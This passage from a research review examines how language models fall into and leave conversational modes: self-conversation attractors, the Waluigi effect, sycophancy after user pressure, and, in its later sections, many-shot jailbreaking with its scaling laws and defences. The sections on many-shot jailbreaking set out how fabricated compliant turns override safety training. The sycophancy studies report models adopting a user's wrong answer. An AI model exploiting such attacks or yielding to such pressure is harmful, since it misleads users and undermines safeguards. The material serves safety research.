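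These wrong solutions came from a few of the tested models, so a model was often given another model's mistakes. When Cheng and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revise its own solutions, its accuracy gradually fell. Accuracy improved when they instead took the most common answer from independent attempts.

### Where conversations settle

A two-state chain approaches the same long-run share of refusals whichever state it starts in. Open-ended conversations may also tend towards particular endpoints, called attractors. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* looked for them in 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. The researchers paired some models with copies of themselves and others with different models. They converted each reply into a list of 384 numbers representing its meaning, then subtracted the average for its topic.

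When models debated copies of themselves, their replies started out similar across models and then moved apart. The researchers measured the separation by dividing the average squared distance to the nearest other model's final replies by the spread of a model's own. They report scores from 1.50 to 4.08 and treat any score above 1 as a sign of separation. But if $W_A$ and $W_B$ are the spreads of the two models' final replies and $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are their averages, the score for model $A$ works out as

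$$S_A=1+\frac{W_B+\lVert\mu_A-\mu_B\rVert^2}{W_A}$$

No model can score below 1, and two models with identical final replies would both score 2. Four of the eight reported scores are below 2, so this measure does not show that each model has its own endpoint.

Other results are more convincing. Selected debates ended in similar places when run three times, and models still moved apart when they had neutral roles instead of opposing sides. When another model rated the style of the replies, Claude Haiku 4.5 commented on the conversation itself far more than any other model, averaging 0.331 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.116 for Qwen 3.5. These findings suggest models have characteristic habits in long debates. A stronger test of an attractor would be to push a conversation away from its usual endpoint and see whether it returns.

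Different models also influenced each other. Their final replies were on average 23.6% closer together than when each had debated a copy of itself. On a scale where 0 means no movement towards the partner's usual endpoint and 1 means moving all the way, Claude Haiku moved least, at 0.27, and GPT-4.1 nano moved most, at 0.67. These exact figures are uncertain, because random variation in a model's usual endpoint would also produce some apparent movement. Style ratings support the general pattern, since models commented on the conversation more when they debated Claude Haiku than when they debated themselves.

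### Claude talking to itself

The best-known example of an attractor comes from Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's 2025 system card for the model describes conversations between two copies given minimal instructions, such as being told they had complete freedom. In 90–100% of cases, the conversation soon turned to consciousness or the models' own existence, then to expressions of gratitude and spiritual or poetic language. By turn 30, most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, emojis or near-empty messages. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor and reported that it had not trained the model to behave this way.

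In 200 open-ended conversations of 30 turns each, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per transcript. The model also reached the same state within 50 turns in about 13% of interactions in automated safety tests, where it had a specific task or role. One of these interactions began with the model planning a criminal network.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* compares the pattern to repeatedly copying an AI-generated image, which can turn a slight bias into a caricature. Two copies of a model have the same tendencies, so each may return a slightly stronger version of what the other wrote. In the refusal example, one reply's influence is multiplied by 0.57 each turn and soon disappears. If each reply instead strengthened a theme by 5%, the theme would be more than four times as strong after 30 turns. A human user would normally interrupt this by changing the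 subject or responding less enthusiastically.

When Anthropic let the copies end the conversation, they usually ended it after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other at length, but they typically hadn't reached the spiritual stage. The final state therefore depended on forcing the conversation to continue as well as on the model's tendencies.

Later Claude models settle on subjects other than spiritual bliss, so bliss is not a general endpoint for Claude or for language models as a whole. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions* summarises tests with 200 conversations per model. The most common topic for Claude Opus 4.6 was whether its behaviour was a performance (about 46% of conversations). For Claude Haiku 4.5 it was the conversation itself (about 50%), which matches its habit in the debates. *Section 7* of the same notes reports that half of Claude Mythos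 Preview's conversations centred on uncertainty, and that 55% ended in coherent loops about the conversation instead of bliss or strings of emojis.

### Sudden or gradual change

A small exploratory study of Llama 3.1 70B suggests that models stop following an instruction suddenly rather than gradually. It covered 26 long conversations, 14 testing an instruction never to use contractions and 12 testing safety instructions. The model broke its instructions in 21 conversations, and the change was sharp in 20 of them, most often around turn 10.

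The formula of Bigelow and colleagues implies that behaviour can change sharply without a sudden change inside the model. The first violation also always looks abrupt, because a reply either contains a contraction or doesn't. The study recorded activations only every five turns, which is too seldom to distinguish a sudden change from a fast but gradual one. It found no rise in variability before the break, although many systems become more variable as they approach a tipping point. To settle the question, researchers would need to rerun the same conversations many times and estimate the probability of a violation at every turn.

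## How reliably a model leaves a mode

Carryover figures describe how long a mode lasts when nobody tries to end it. But users often try to end one by withdrawing a claim, asking for a different style or telling the model to start again. These requests may fail because the text that set the mode is still in the context. On the most pessimistic view, some modes can't be ended, and once a chatbot turns hostile, it will stay hostile.

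### The Waluigi argument

Nardo argued for this view in a 2023 essay, *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, named after the villainous double of Nintendo's character Luigi. In Nardo's account, a prompt that describes a polite assistant fits two kinds of character, one who is polite and one who is only pretending to be. Stories often contain hidden villains and broken rules, so a model trained on them gives the pretender some weight, and its replies are a mixture of what the two characters would write.

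One rude reply all but rules out a sincerely polite character, who is almost never rude, but a polite reply doesn't rule out a character who is only pretending, since the pretender is also polite most of the time. Nardo therefore conjectured that conversations tend to switch to the pretender and stay there. As evidence, Nardo cited conversations in which Bing's chatbot became hostile and never became friendly again.

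One rude reply shifts the odds toward the pretender much more than one polite reply shifts them back, but the change isn't permanent. Suppose the sincere character is rude in 0.1% of replies and the pretender in 30%. One rude reply multiplies the odds of the pretender by $0.30/0.001=300$. Each polite reply multiplies them by $0.70/0.999\approx0.70$, so about 16 polite replies cancel one rude one.

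| Replies so far | Probability of the pretender | Chance that the next reply is rude |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.4% |
| One rude | 75% | 23% |
| One rude, then 8 polite | 15% | 5% |
| One rude, then 16 polite | 1% | 0.4% |

In this example, a model that reads only its own replies would follow the rude one with 16 polite ones about a quarter of the time. A user can raise that chance by writing messages that fit a conversation with a polite assistant. The exit is also slow because the rude character often replies politely. If it were rude 99% of the time, a single polite reply would cut the odds that the model is playing that character by a factor of 100.

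Readers of the essay made a similar objection. In one reader's example, the sincere character always writes "A", the pretender writes "A" or "B" with equal probability, and the two start out equally likely. Each "A" makes the sincere character more likely, so the chance of ever seeing a "B" is 50%, not 100%. Others replied that a model with a limited context window loses old evidence. With a window of ten replies, the pretender's probability can never fall below 1 in 1,025, so a "B" must come eventually. If the pretender then stops pretending and writes only "B", the model never returns to the sincere character.

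Nardo agreed that a limited window favours the pretender but conceded that the change is not inevitable, since a model could also get stuck in some other way, such as repeating one word. The change can also take a very long time. In this example, the chance of a "B" at its lowest is 1 in 2,050 per reply, and about 1 in 2 million with a window of 20 replies.

Fiction also contains villains who reform and heroes who only pretend to be bad. One reader suggested congratulating Bing on fooling its creators into thinking it was hostile, so that it could now be friendly. Nardo answered that such double agents probably have little weight, and would still be deceptive and reveal forbidden information.

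Chatbots do revert. When another reader tried Nardo's own jailbreak on ChatGPT, the model explained how to hotwire a car, warned that this was illegal, and then refused the next forbidden request in the same story. This is a single informal test, but assigned personas also fade towards the default assistant, especially when users make ordinary requests. Post-training seems to have made models tend to return to the default assistant. The Bing conversations are weaker evidence, because people mostly share the ones that go wrong.

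### Asking a model to ignore earlier pressure

The most detailed measurements of how models leave a mode concern sycophancy. In *Reset Is Not Recovery*, Shnaidman (2026) tested seven open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on 500 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and 500 from MMLU-Pro, which contains harder academic questions. In each conversation, the user pushed the same wrong answer three times, first tentatively and finally as definitely correct. Shnaidman then tried nine ways of undoing the pressure.

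Hysteresis is a term from physics for an effect that outlasts its cause. The *hysteresis gap* is the extra probability that a model still gives to the wrong answer $w$ after an attempted reset:

$$\Delta=p_{\text{reset}}(w)-p_{\text{clean}}(w)$$

The clean probability comes from asking the same question with no pressure beforehand. A gap of zero means the model is no more likely to give the wrong answer than without the pressure.

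Pressure raised Mistral-7B's average probability of the wrong answer on MMLU-Pro from 0.091 to 0.915, and it fell only to 0.750 when the user asked the model to reset and ignore the earlier preference. For Qwen2.5-14B on TruthfulQA, the probability rose from 0.076 to 0.933 under pressure and fell to 0.113 after the reset request. In log-odds, the request reversed about 1.3 of the 4.7 that pressure had added for Mistral, and 4.7 of the 5.1 for Qwen. The log-odds figures are rough because they are calculated from average probabilities.

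The gap was larger on MMLU-Pro than on TruthfulQA for all seven models. A plausible reason is that the models had learned fewer of the MMLU-Pro answers, so they had less information to counter the user's claim. Without pressure, Qwen2.5-14B answered 76% of the TruthfulQA questions correctly but only 46% of the MMLU-Pro questions.

Shnaidman counted a model as recovered on a question set only if it met five conditions, each compared with the clean results:

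- The hysteresis gap was within 0.025 of zero.
- Accuracy was at most 1 percentage point lower.
- The probability of the correct answer was at most 0.025 lower.
- Entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the options, was at most 0.1 higher.
- The probability of the model's top choice was at most 0.1 lower.

The table shows how many of the 14 combinations of model and question set recovered under eight of the nine operations.

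| Operation | What the model reads before answering | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reset | Full history and a request to ignore it | 2 |
| Retraction | Full history and the user's admission of error | 2 |
| System reset | Full history and a system-level warning about pressure | 2 |
| Self-checking | Full history and an instruction to verify the answer | 3 |
| Neutral summary | A two-message summary that doesn't identify the wrong answer | 11 |
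| Factual reconstruction | A form with the question, the options and no user claims | 12 |
| Truncation | The reset request and the question | 14 |
| Deletion | The question alone | 14 |

The strict criterion makes the verbal resets look weaker than they were. Qwen2.5-14B on TruthfulQA counts as a failure, although the reset removed most of the effect. But a looser rule raises the first three counts only from 2 to 3, so the contrast with removing the text doesn't depend on the thresholds. One of the two successes for the ordinary reset appears to be Llama 3.1 8B on TruthfulQA, which should have counted as a failure under the stated criterion because the wrong answer ended up 0.058 less likely than in the clean condition.

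Deletion scores perfectly by design, because it leaves the same prompt that produced the clean result. Truncation is a fairer test, since the prompt still contains a request to ignore an earlier preference. The two rewriting methods may have failed because their new wording shifted the results just enough to miss a narrow threshold. Lingering pressure from the user probably isn't the cause, because neither text reveals which answer the user had pushed.

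Self-checking also had little chance to work, because models were told to verify the answer internally and reply with a single letter, so they couldn't write out any reasoning. Reasoning models might do better, since Qwen3 models with thinking switched on resisted earlier errors in Sinha and colleagues' running-total experiment.

In five combinations with large gaps, removing only some of the user's three messages left most of the gap. Removing the strongest message lowered the average gap from 0.462 to 0.408. Removing the two stronger messages lowered it to 0.278, so 60% of the gap remained when the only message left was a tentative suggestion. Removing all three lowered it to 0.001.

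In the ninth operation, the user added trusted evidence to the full history. Accuracy across all 14 combinations was 92.9%, compared with 36.8% after an ordinary reset, and models chose the user's wrong answer 4.3% of the time instead of 41.2%. But Shnaidman built this evidence from the benchmarks' reference answers. No model had answered more than 46% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly without pressure, yet average accuracy on them rose to 90% with the evidence. The models were evidently using new information as well as recovering from the pressure. The result shows that good evidence, when it is available, can outweigh a misleading history.

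### What the pressure leaves behind

Neither the length of the conversation nor the user's confidence explains the gap. A neutral conversation of the same length produced a gap of −0.007, and repeated insistence on the correct answer didn't make the model favor the wrong one. Merely mentioning the wrong answer did raise its average probability, from 0.101 to 0.265 after a statement that some people mention it, and to 0.173 even after a statement that it was incorrect.

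To find out what persisted, Shnaidman shuffled the letters attached to the options and had the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, answer again. The model chose the old letter about as often as chance would predict, but it chose the text of the wrong answer, now under a new letter, for 55% of the TruthfulQA questions and 60% of the MMLU-Pro questions. The effect therefore followed the content of the answer, which rules out simple copying of a letter. Before the shuffle, the figures were 73% and 81%, so the familiar lettering may have strengthened the effect.

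The carried-state reading predicts that a mode will linger after the user cancels it, as this one did. The fresh-inference reading is also consistent with the result, because the transcript still contains the user's three claims and the model's replies to them. A reasoner who fully believed the retraction would disregard those claims, so the result shows at most that the models inferred imperfectly. The success of deletion doesn't show which reading is correct, just as clearing the context didn't for Bing.

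Shnaidman also notes that the experiment doesn't separate the user's pressure from the model's tendency to stay consistent with its earlier answers. Researchers could separate them by keeping the user's messages and rewriting the model's answers, as Li and colleagues did when they replaced replies with "Acknowledged".

These results come from models that are small by current standards and from questions with fixed options. Exploratory tests with open-ended answers gave weaker effects that varied more between models. The large models in everyday use may recover more easily, but these experiments didn't include any.

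### Switching between simple tasks

In ordinary language, it is hard to say how much evidence a model should need before it changes course. Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Sticks*, used a setting where this is clear. They trained small transformers from scratch on sequences of number pairs, in which each input $x=(x_1,x_2)$ came with an output from either a linear or a quadratic function:

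$$y=w_1x_1+w_2x_2\qquad\text{or}\qquad y=\frac{w_1x_1^2+w_2x_2^2}{\sqrt3}$$

The two weights stayed fixed within a training sequence. In the tests, the researchers showed a model up to 20 linear examples followed by up to 20 quadratic ones, then asked for the next quadratic output.

Only two numbers are unknown, so a learner that noticed the switch and ignored the linear examples would need very few quadratic ones. When there were no linear examples, the error was almost always near zero after more than two quadratic examples. When linear examples came first, the error was higher, and it grew with the number of linear examples. Further quadratic examples reduced the error, but each one helped less than the last. The number of examples needed to recover depended on how long the old task had lasted and on how the researchers had trained the model.

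Models trained on linear functions and then only on quadratic ones recovered fastest. Those trained on linear functions and then on a mixture recovered more slowly. Models that received both kinds in random order from the start did worst, and after a long run of linear examples they improved only slightly with more quadratic ones. Random order gives a model the most experience of changing tasks, but the task changed only between training sequences, so no model had practised switching within a sequence, as the test required.

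When Rød and colleagues reversed the test, so that quadratic examples came first, the sequentially trained models did much worse. Their fast recovery in the original test therefore probably came more from a bias towards the task they had learned last than from a general ability to switch. Mixed and random training gave similar results in both directions.

A model would tend to stay in a mode if it had learned that each sequence follows a single rule. Xie and colleagues' account of in-context learning relies on the same regularity in ordinary documents. Training can instead teach a model that the rule may change partway through, as it did for the Qwen3 models that learned to follow the most recent thinking flag. Rød and colleagues caution that their small models show how interference can work but don't predict its size in large language models.

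### Some switches are much easier than others

*Overcoming State Inertia* (Liao, 2025) tested whether Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, could leave seven kinds of pattern. Each of 140 conversations built up a pattern over roughly 17,000 to 27,000 tokens, then ended with a message that required something different. The last column shows the results after a proposed fix.

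| Established pattern | New demand | Success, original model | Success, with fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespearean English | Modern slang | 100% | 95% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | The answer only | 100% | 100% |
| Naming a country's capital | Naming its currency | 95% | 95% |
| "A" stands for apple | "A" stands for ant | 95% | 100% |
| 500-word essays | One word | 45% | 55% |
| Logs in JSON, a data format | A table in Markdown | 25% | 55% |
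| Ordinary description | No use of the letter "e" | 5% | 20% |

Liao attributes these failures to the latest instruction receiving a smaller share of attention as old text accumulates. But all the histories were very long, and the model still dropped Shakespearean English every time, so the amount of old text can't fully explain the failures. JSON may be harder to leave because its brackets and quotation marks make each next symbol easy to predict. In one failure, the model produced a JSON entry labelled "Markdown" with the value "Table". The entry reflected the new request but kept the old layout, which fits the idea that the model was copying the earlier pattern.

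The 5% figure is weak evidence of persistence, because avoiding the letter "e" is difficult even in a new conversation. Liao doesn't report how often the model succeeded without the long history, so it's unclear how many of the failures came from the old pattern.

Results were also uneven in programming conversations. The model kept using the old approach 12% of the time when asked to replace insecure code, but 76% of the time when asked to change programming style completely. In another test, a 16,000-token text gave a variable the same value about 100 times, then changed it once near the end. The model reported the new value only 27% of the time.

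The fix combines extra training with a change to the attention scores. The training uses pairs of replies, and rewards the one that suits the current conversation over one that would have suited an earlier session. The change to attention lowers the score of a message $d$ turns back by

$$\lambda\,\frac{d}{\tau},\qquad \lambda=0.5,\ \tau=8$$

Attention weights depend exponentially on these scores, so the weight of a message eight turns back is multiplied by $e^{-0.5}\approx0.61$ relative to the current turn, and the weight of one 40 turns back by about 0.08. The system prompt is exempt so that safety instructions don't fade. A second version of the fix makes old text fade faster when the latest message closely resembles an earlier one, because corrections often repeat the words they correct.

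With the fix, the share of correct answers in the variable test rose from 27% to 78%. Average success on the seven switches rose only from 66.4% to 74.3%, and most of that gain came from the switch from JSON to Markdown. On the programming tasks, the model kept to the old approach in 37.4% of cases, down from 41.5%. The fix evidently helps most when one recent update conflicts with a large amount of repeated text.

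### Removing text without losing the conversation

Deleting the whole conversation is rarely practical, because it also contains facts the user still needs. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, tested how removing different parts of the history affected replies in real conversations, using GPT-5.2 and three smaller open models. A judge model compared replies written with the full history to replies written with less of it. Quality fell substantially when the researchers deleted the whole history. When they kept the user's messages and reduced each earlier assistant reply to one sentence, quality was often as good as or better than with the full history.

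In one example from Huang and colleagues, a user asked for code that used a method called UMAP and later asked for a different method, t-SNE. With the earlier reply in the context, the model carried over a setting from the UMAP code and introduced a bug, but it wrote correct code when that reply was removed. The researchers also found that 36.4% of the user messages after the first could be answered without any history, which helps explain why removing text often did little harm. Software for long coding sessions already relies on a similar step, compaction, mainly to save space.

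Deleting a message can leave some of its information in the conversation. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) considers a user who wants a model to forget the sentence "I live in Paris". Deleting that message isn't enough, because later ones may contain information derived from it, such as a reply that recommends nearby restaurants. The same problem arises when old messages drop out of a limited context window. A mode is probably even harder to remove this way, since every reply written in it is another example of it.

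Together, the experiments suggest only a rough order of reliability, because they cover different models and different kinds of mode.

| Way out | What still favours the old mode | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| New conversation | Nothing in the context | Complete |
| Neutral summary of the old text | Whatever the summary repeats | High |
| Switch built in by training | The full history | High, but only for modes the developer planned for |
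| Decisive new evidence | The full history | High for factual errors, if the evidence is sound |
| Instruction to change style, format or task | The full history | Anywhere from 5% to 100% |
| Retraction or request to ignore | The full history | Low in small models |
| Ordinary messages that don't fit the mode | The full history | Slow and uncertain |

Removing text works better than countermanding it because a countermand only adds one more piece of evidence. In log-odds, it subtracts an amount that may not match the total built up by the earlier text, whereas removal eliminates that text's contribution, however large. A countermand may also have to name what it cancels, and naming a wrong answer made it slightly more attractive even when the statement called it incorrect. General instructions work no better. When Liao used a system prompt to insist that the model prioritise the latest instruction,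 its win rate against the unprompted model was only 44.1%.

### When a mode should persist

A user who asks for replies in French, sets up a role-play or explains a project's coding rules wants the model to stay in that mode without reminders, so easy exit isn't always desirable. Persistence also preserves corrections as well as errors. When Shnaidman's simulated user had insisted on the correct answer and then asked the model to ignore that insistence, the model still gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.755.

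It can also be unclear how long a new message should apply. Liao gives the example of a user who loves spicy food and later mentions a stomach ache. A good assistant would suggest something mild today without concluding that the user's tastes have changed for good. Liao acknowledges that the similarity-based version of the fix can make this kind of mistake. If a user adds a detail to an earlier preference, the two messages look alike, so the method may suppress the original even though it still applies.

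Tests that reward a model only for leaving a mode can favour one that forgets too much. When Liao increased the penalty on old text to $\lambda=0.9$, the model ignored almost all of the history but still scored high on resolving conflicts, because the judge favoured replies to the latest message. A fairer test would pair every conversation in which the user ends a mode with one in which the user changes the subject but expects the mode to continue.

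## Why many examples in one prompt can override safety training

People who want a model in a particular mode can write the earlier turns of the conversation themselves. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) reported that a prompt with enough examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests can lead a model to comply with a final request it would otherwise refuse. A jailbreak is a way to get a model to do what its safety training should prevent. This one worked on models from several companies, including Claude 2.0, GPT-4 and Llama 2. Five examples had no effect on Claude 2.0, but hundreds worked consistently.

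### A power law

Anil and colleagues measured a model's surprise at a harmful reply, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives it. A reply with a probability of one half has a surprise of about 0.7, and a reply with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a surprise of about 6.9. After $n$ examples, the average surprise was close to

$$-\mathbb{E}[\log P]=C\,n^{-\alpha}+F$$

$C$ sets the surprise at the start, $\alpha$ sets how quickly it falls, and $F$ is a floor. If $F$ is zero, the curve is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, so the researchers call $C$ the intercept and $\alpha$ the slope.

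Models also improved at harmless tasks, such as trivia and logic questions, according to the same kind of law. The attack therefore probably relies on ordinary in-context learning, so a defence that stops a model learning from harmful examples might also stop it learning from useful ones.

In this invented example, an attack succeeds once the surprise falls to 0.7, and the floor is zero.

| Model | $C$ | $\alpha$ | Surprise after 1 example | After 100 | After 400 | Examples needed |
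|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before extra training | 7 | 0.5 | 7 | 0.7 | 0.35 | 100 |
| Harmful reply less likely at the start | 14 | 0.5 | 14 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 400 |
| Flatter slope | 7 | 0.1 | 7 | 4.4 | 3.8 | 10 billion |

Doubling $C$ makes the harmful reply about a thousand times less likely at the start, but the attack then needs only four times as many examples. Reducing the slope doesn't change the reply's initial likelihood, but it raises the number of examples needed far beyond what any context window can hold, and with a slope of zero, no number would be enough.

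Anil and colleagues found that ordinary safety training, whether supervised or by reinforcement learning, raised the intercept but left the slope almost unchanged. The same happened when they trained models to respond well to attacks with up to ten examples and tested them on attacks with up to 30. A higher intercept may protect a model whose context window is too short to hold the extra examples an attack would then need. But the researchers warn that an attacker could lower the intercept again by adding a different jailbreak.

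### What safety training changes

The power law describes the trend but doesn't explain it. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) derived an alternative from the idea that a model infers which task its examples come from. The law compares the task in the examples ($+$) with everything else the model might be doing ($-$). After $n$ examples, the probability of another example of the same kind is

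$$p_n=\frac{(P^+)^{Kn+1}\rho^+ + (P^-)^{Kn+1}\rho^-}{(P^+)^{Kn}\rho^+ + (P^-)^{Kn}\rho^-}$$

The terms $\rho^+$ and $\rho^-$ are the prior probabilities of the two possibilities. $P^+$ is the probability of such an example if the model is doing the task, and $P^-$ is its probability otherwise. $K$ measures how much evidence one example carries. The result is an average of $P^+$ and $P^-$, weighted by how probable each possibility has become. The log-odds of the task are

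$$\log\frac{\rho^+}{\rho^-}+Kn\log\frac{P^+}{P^-}$$

This is again a prior plus evidence, as in the formula of Bigelow and colleagues, but here every example adds the same amount of evidence. Suppose the prior odds of harmful compliance are 1 to 1,000, $K$ is 1, and each example is twice as likely under harmful compliance as under the alternative. Ten examples make the two possibilities about equally likely. If safety training cut the prior odds to 1 to 1,000,000, twenty examples would have the same effect. Training would give lasting protection only if it changed the evidence term, for instance by bringing $P^+$ and $P^-$ closer together.

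To find out which term training changes, Arora and colleagues trained small networks on artificial text from five hidden processes, as Xie and colleagues had done. They then suppressed four of the processes, either by supervised fine-tuning on text from the fifth alone or by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trained the networks to prefer text from the fifth to text from the others. Finally, they gave the networks examples from a suppressed process and measured how quickly the behaviour returned.

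Small amounts of further training changed the networks' priors strongly but left most of their knowledge of each process intact, so examples could bring the suppressed behaviour back. Larger networks needed more fine-tuning before their priors shifted. DPO changed more of the underlying knowledge than fine-tuning did, and made the networks worse at predicting the process it was meant to favour.

Arora and colleagues also compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training. Post-training had lowered the prior for harmful replies and for three undesirable personality traits, but with enough examples, both versions came to treat the harmful behaviour as the task. The researchers conclude that real post-training changes only the prior, which agrees with Anil and colleagues' finding about the intercept.

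This conclusion depends on accepting the Bayesian law. Across seven real models, three formulas without a prior fitted about equally well, with average errors of 0.160–0.168 compared with 0.163 for the Bayesian law. The Bayesian law did best at predicting the rest of a curve from its first 5%, but the researchers ran that test only on the small artificial networks.

Some evidence also suggests that preference training changes how a model interprets examples. In *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, Dai and Patel (2026) mixed harmful examples with ordinary ones, in which an assistant answers a harmless question. They tested several training stages of OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model, on 1,404 harmful requests. After supervised fine-tuning alone, ordinary examples made the model more likely to comply with a harmful request, and by their regression, 31 such examples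 raised the odds by about 38%. After preference training with DPO, the effect was no longer detectable.

The fine-tuned model apparently treated ordinary helpfulness as evidence of an assistant that does whatever it is asked, and the later model did not. In Bayesian terms, the evidence changed, not only the prior. This finding comes from a single series of models, so it may not hold for other training methods.

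### Copying, dilution or inference

According to the mode account, putting many examples in one prompt can override safety training because the model uses them as evidence of what kind of assistant is speaking. The attack might instead work because the model copies a pattern, or because a long input weakens the influence of the system prompt.

Dai and Patel kept the total number of examples fixed and varied the share that were harmful. Compliance generally rose with that share in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3.1 32B and Gemma 4 31B, so these models were responding to what the assistant had agreed to do in the examples. If they had only copied the habit of saying yes, ordinary examples should have worked as well as harmful ones. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B rarely complied, whatever the share of harmful examples.

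Dai and Patel also began every example reply with a fixed phrase and checked whether the model reused it. The models did copy the phrase, but copying was neither necessary nor sufficient for compliance. Llama began 86.9% of its refusals with a neutral phrase, copying the format without complying. Gemma began only 0.1% of its refusals and 52.1% of its compliant replies with an agreeable phrase, so nearly half of its harmful replies did not copy the phrase.

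*What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for dilution. It found that the length of the context mattered more than the content of the examples. But when Dai and Patel lengthened the context with 31 ordinary examples, the odds of complying with harmful requests roughly halved for both Llama and Gemma, whereas dilution predicts that they would rise. *When Refusals Fail* (2025), a study of models working as agents, likewise found that some models refused much more often after a certain amount of padding. Length evidently affects refusals, but not in a consistent direction. A weaker system prompt also can't be the whole explanation, because models learn to refuse mainly in training and usually refuse even without a system prompt.

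The mode account explains the Llama and Gemma results more naturally. Ordinary helpful answers are evidence that the default assistant is responding, and that assistant also refuses harmful requests. But the account doesn't predict how strongly a given model will respond to such examples. They had no detectable effect on the finished OLMo model, and 31 of them raised GPT-OSS's odds of complying slightly, by about 12%.

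With 32 examples of each kind, compliance in the three susceptible models was 13–35 percentage points lower when the ordinary examples came last than when they came first. Adding up the evidence from the examples can't explain this difference, just as it couldn't explain the effect of reordering examples in the work of Xie and colleagues. These models seem to give more weight to recent turns, which would make sense if they had learned that conversations can change direction.

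In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose instead that harmful examples act like temporary fine-tuning. They recorded the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B at the last token of a fixed harmful request. As the number of examples rose from 1 to 16, the activations moved step by step from the region typical of harmful requests to the one typical of harmless requests.

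This is useful evidence that the change builds up gradually inside the model, but a running total of evidence would produce the same movement. The derivation also doesn't explain why more examples cause a larger shift in activations, because its formula averages the effects of the examples instead of adding them.

### Training a model to resist

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, found that training can flatten the slope after all. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 conversations, a mix of attacks that ended in an appropriate reply, ordinary chats, and exercises in continuing a number sequence. They also tested input sanitisation, which removes speaker-role markers from the user's text so that invented assistant turns no longer resemble real ones.

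The table shows the share of appropriate replies, averaged over two judge models, after the longest attacks that reliably fitted in the context window. When the prompt contained no examples, 92–99% of the original model's replies were appropriate.

| Test set | No defence | Sanitisation | Fine-tuning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, same source as training | 55% | 99% | 98% | 97.5% |
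| Harmful requests, second source | 71% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Harmful requests, third source | 78.5% | 100% | 96% | 99.5% |
| Insulting the user | 3.5% | 36.5% | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sanitisation alone stopped the harmful answers but not most of the insults. The researchers suspect it worked partly because this small model couldn't understand the unfamiliar markers that attackers would have to use instead. A larger model might understand them, so fine-tuning may matter more for larger models.

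Fine-tuning stopped the surprise from falling as examples accumulated on three of the four test sets. It still fell on the fourth, which contained harmful requests from the same source as the training data. For those requests, fine-tuning increases the number of examples an attack needs but does not rule it out. Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that the attack would begin to succeed at about 32,000 tokens, roughly four times what the model's context window could hold.

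Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference from Anil and colleagues' results to including sanitised attacks in the training data. The length of the attacks may also matter. Their training attacks contained up to 65 examples and their tests at most 48, whereas Anil and colleagues tested models on attacks up to three times as long as those in training. A slope that is flat within the range of the training data may not stay flat for longer attacks.

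Fine-tuning did little harm to ordinary in-context learning. The fine-tuned model did as well as the original on a task it could learn only from examples, labelling digits as odd or even. It refused fewer harmless requests than the original and scored 7.73 out of 10 on a general conversation test, compared with 7.85 for the original, a difference within the margin of error. But in long, harmless conversations, the judges preferred the original model's replies 52–59% of the time and the fine-tuned model's only 18–23%. The fine-tuned model's replies were still appropriate, but they explained less.

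The researchers also tried steering the model with directions meant to mark which text came from the user and which from the assistant. Weak steering had no effect on the attack, and stronger steering disrupted normal in-context learning too. One would expect this if the attack and ordinary learning share a mechanism, although better directions might separate them.

### Defences in the prompt

A developer who can't retrain a model can still add text to its input. Anil and colleagues tested two such defences on requests involving deception. Adding examples of refusals before the attack reduced its success rate only from 61% to 54%, but adding warnings before and after the attack reduced it to 2%.

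Chen and colleagues found that adding one fixed example of an assistant refusing a harmful request had very different effects depending on its position. On Llama 3.1 8B, an attack with 32 examples succeeded 63.5% of the time without the added refusal, 58.0% with it at the start, 42.5% with it in the middle and 4.2% with it after the final request. One refusal could hardly outweigh 32 harmful examples if they all counted equally, so this is further evidence that recent text has more influence.

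Average scores on seven tests of general ability and long-context work barely changed, from 33.9 to 33.6, and the model refused hardly any more harmless requests. The attack success rates are less certain because the paper reports the baseline inconsistently. It gives 39.5% for undefended Qwen2.5-7B with 32 examples, but elsewhere reports 22.0% with 32 examples and 39.5% only with 256. Both baselines are far above the 3.5% it reports with the defence.

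Examples can also interfere with a safety instruction. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared role prompts, which described the model as a safe assistant, with task prompts, which made safe answers its task. The researchers added three examples of either harmless conversation or refusals, then tested the models against six other kinds of jailbreak. The examples made role prompts up to 4.5 percentage points more effective and task prompts up to 21.2 points less effective.

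The evidence that examples make task prompts less safe is stronger than the evidence that they make role prompts safer. Wang and colleagues report average safety gains of 2.0 and 2.2 points for role prompts, but these averages exclude a reasoning model that became less safe with examples, while the task-prompt averages include it. With all five models included, role prompts gain 0.1 points on average with harmless examples and lose 0.9 points with refusals. Across all four of the study's datasets, examples slightly lowered safety by 0.6 to 0.9 points for role prompts and 3.0 to 4.0 points for task prompts, though the effect varied widely between models.

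Wang and colleagues suggest that examples reinforce a role instruction but draw attention away from a task instruction. The mode account fits the claim about roles, since a refusal is evidence that the assistant is cautious. Attention alone doesn't explain why examples affect the two differently, because role and task instructions both come at the start of the prompt.
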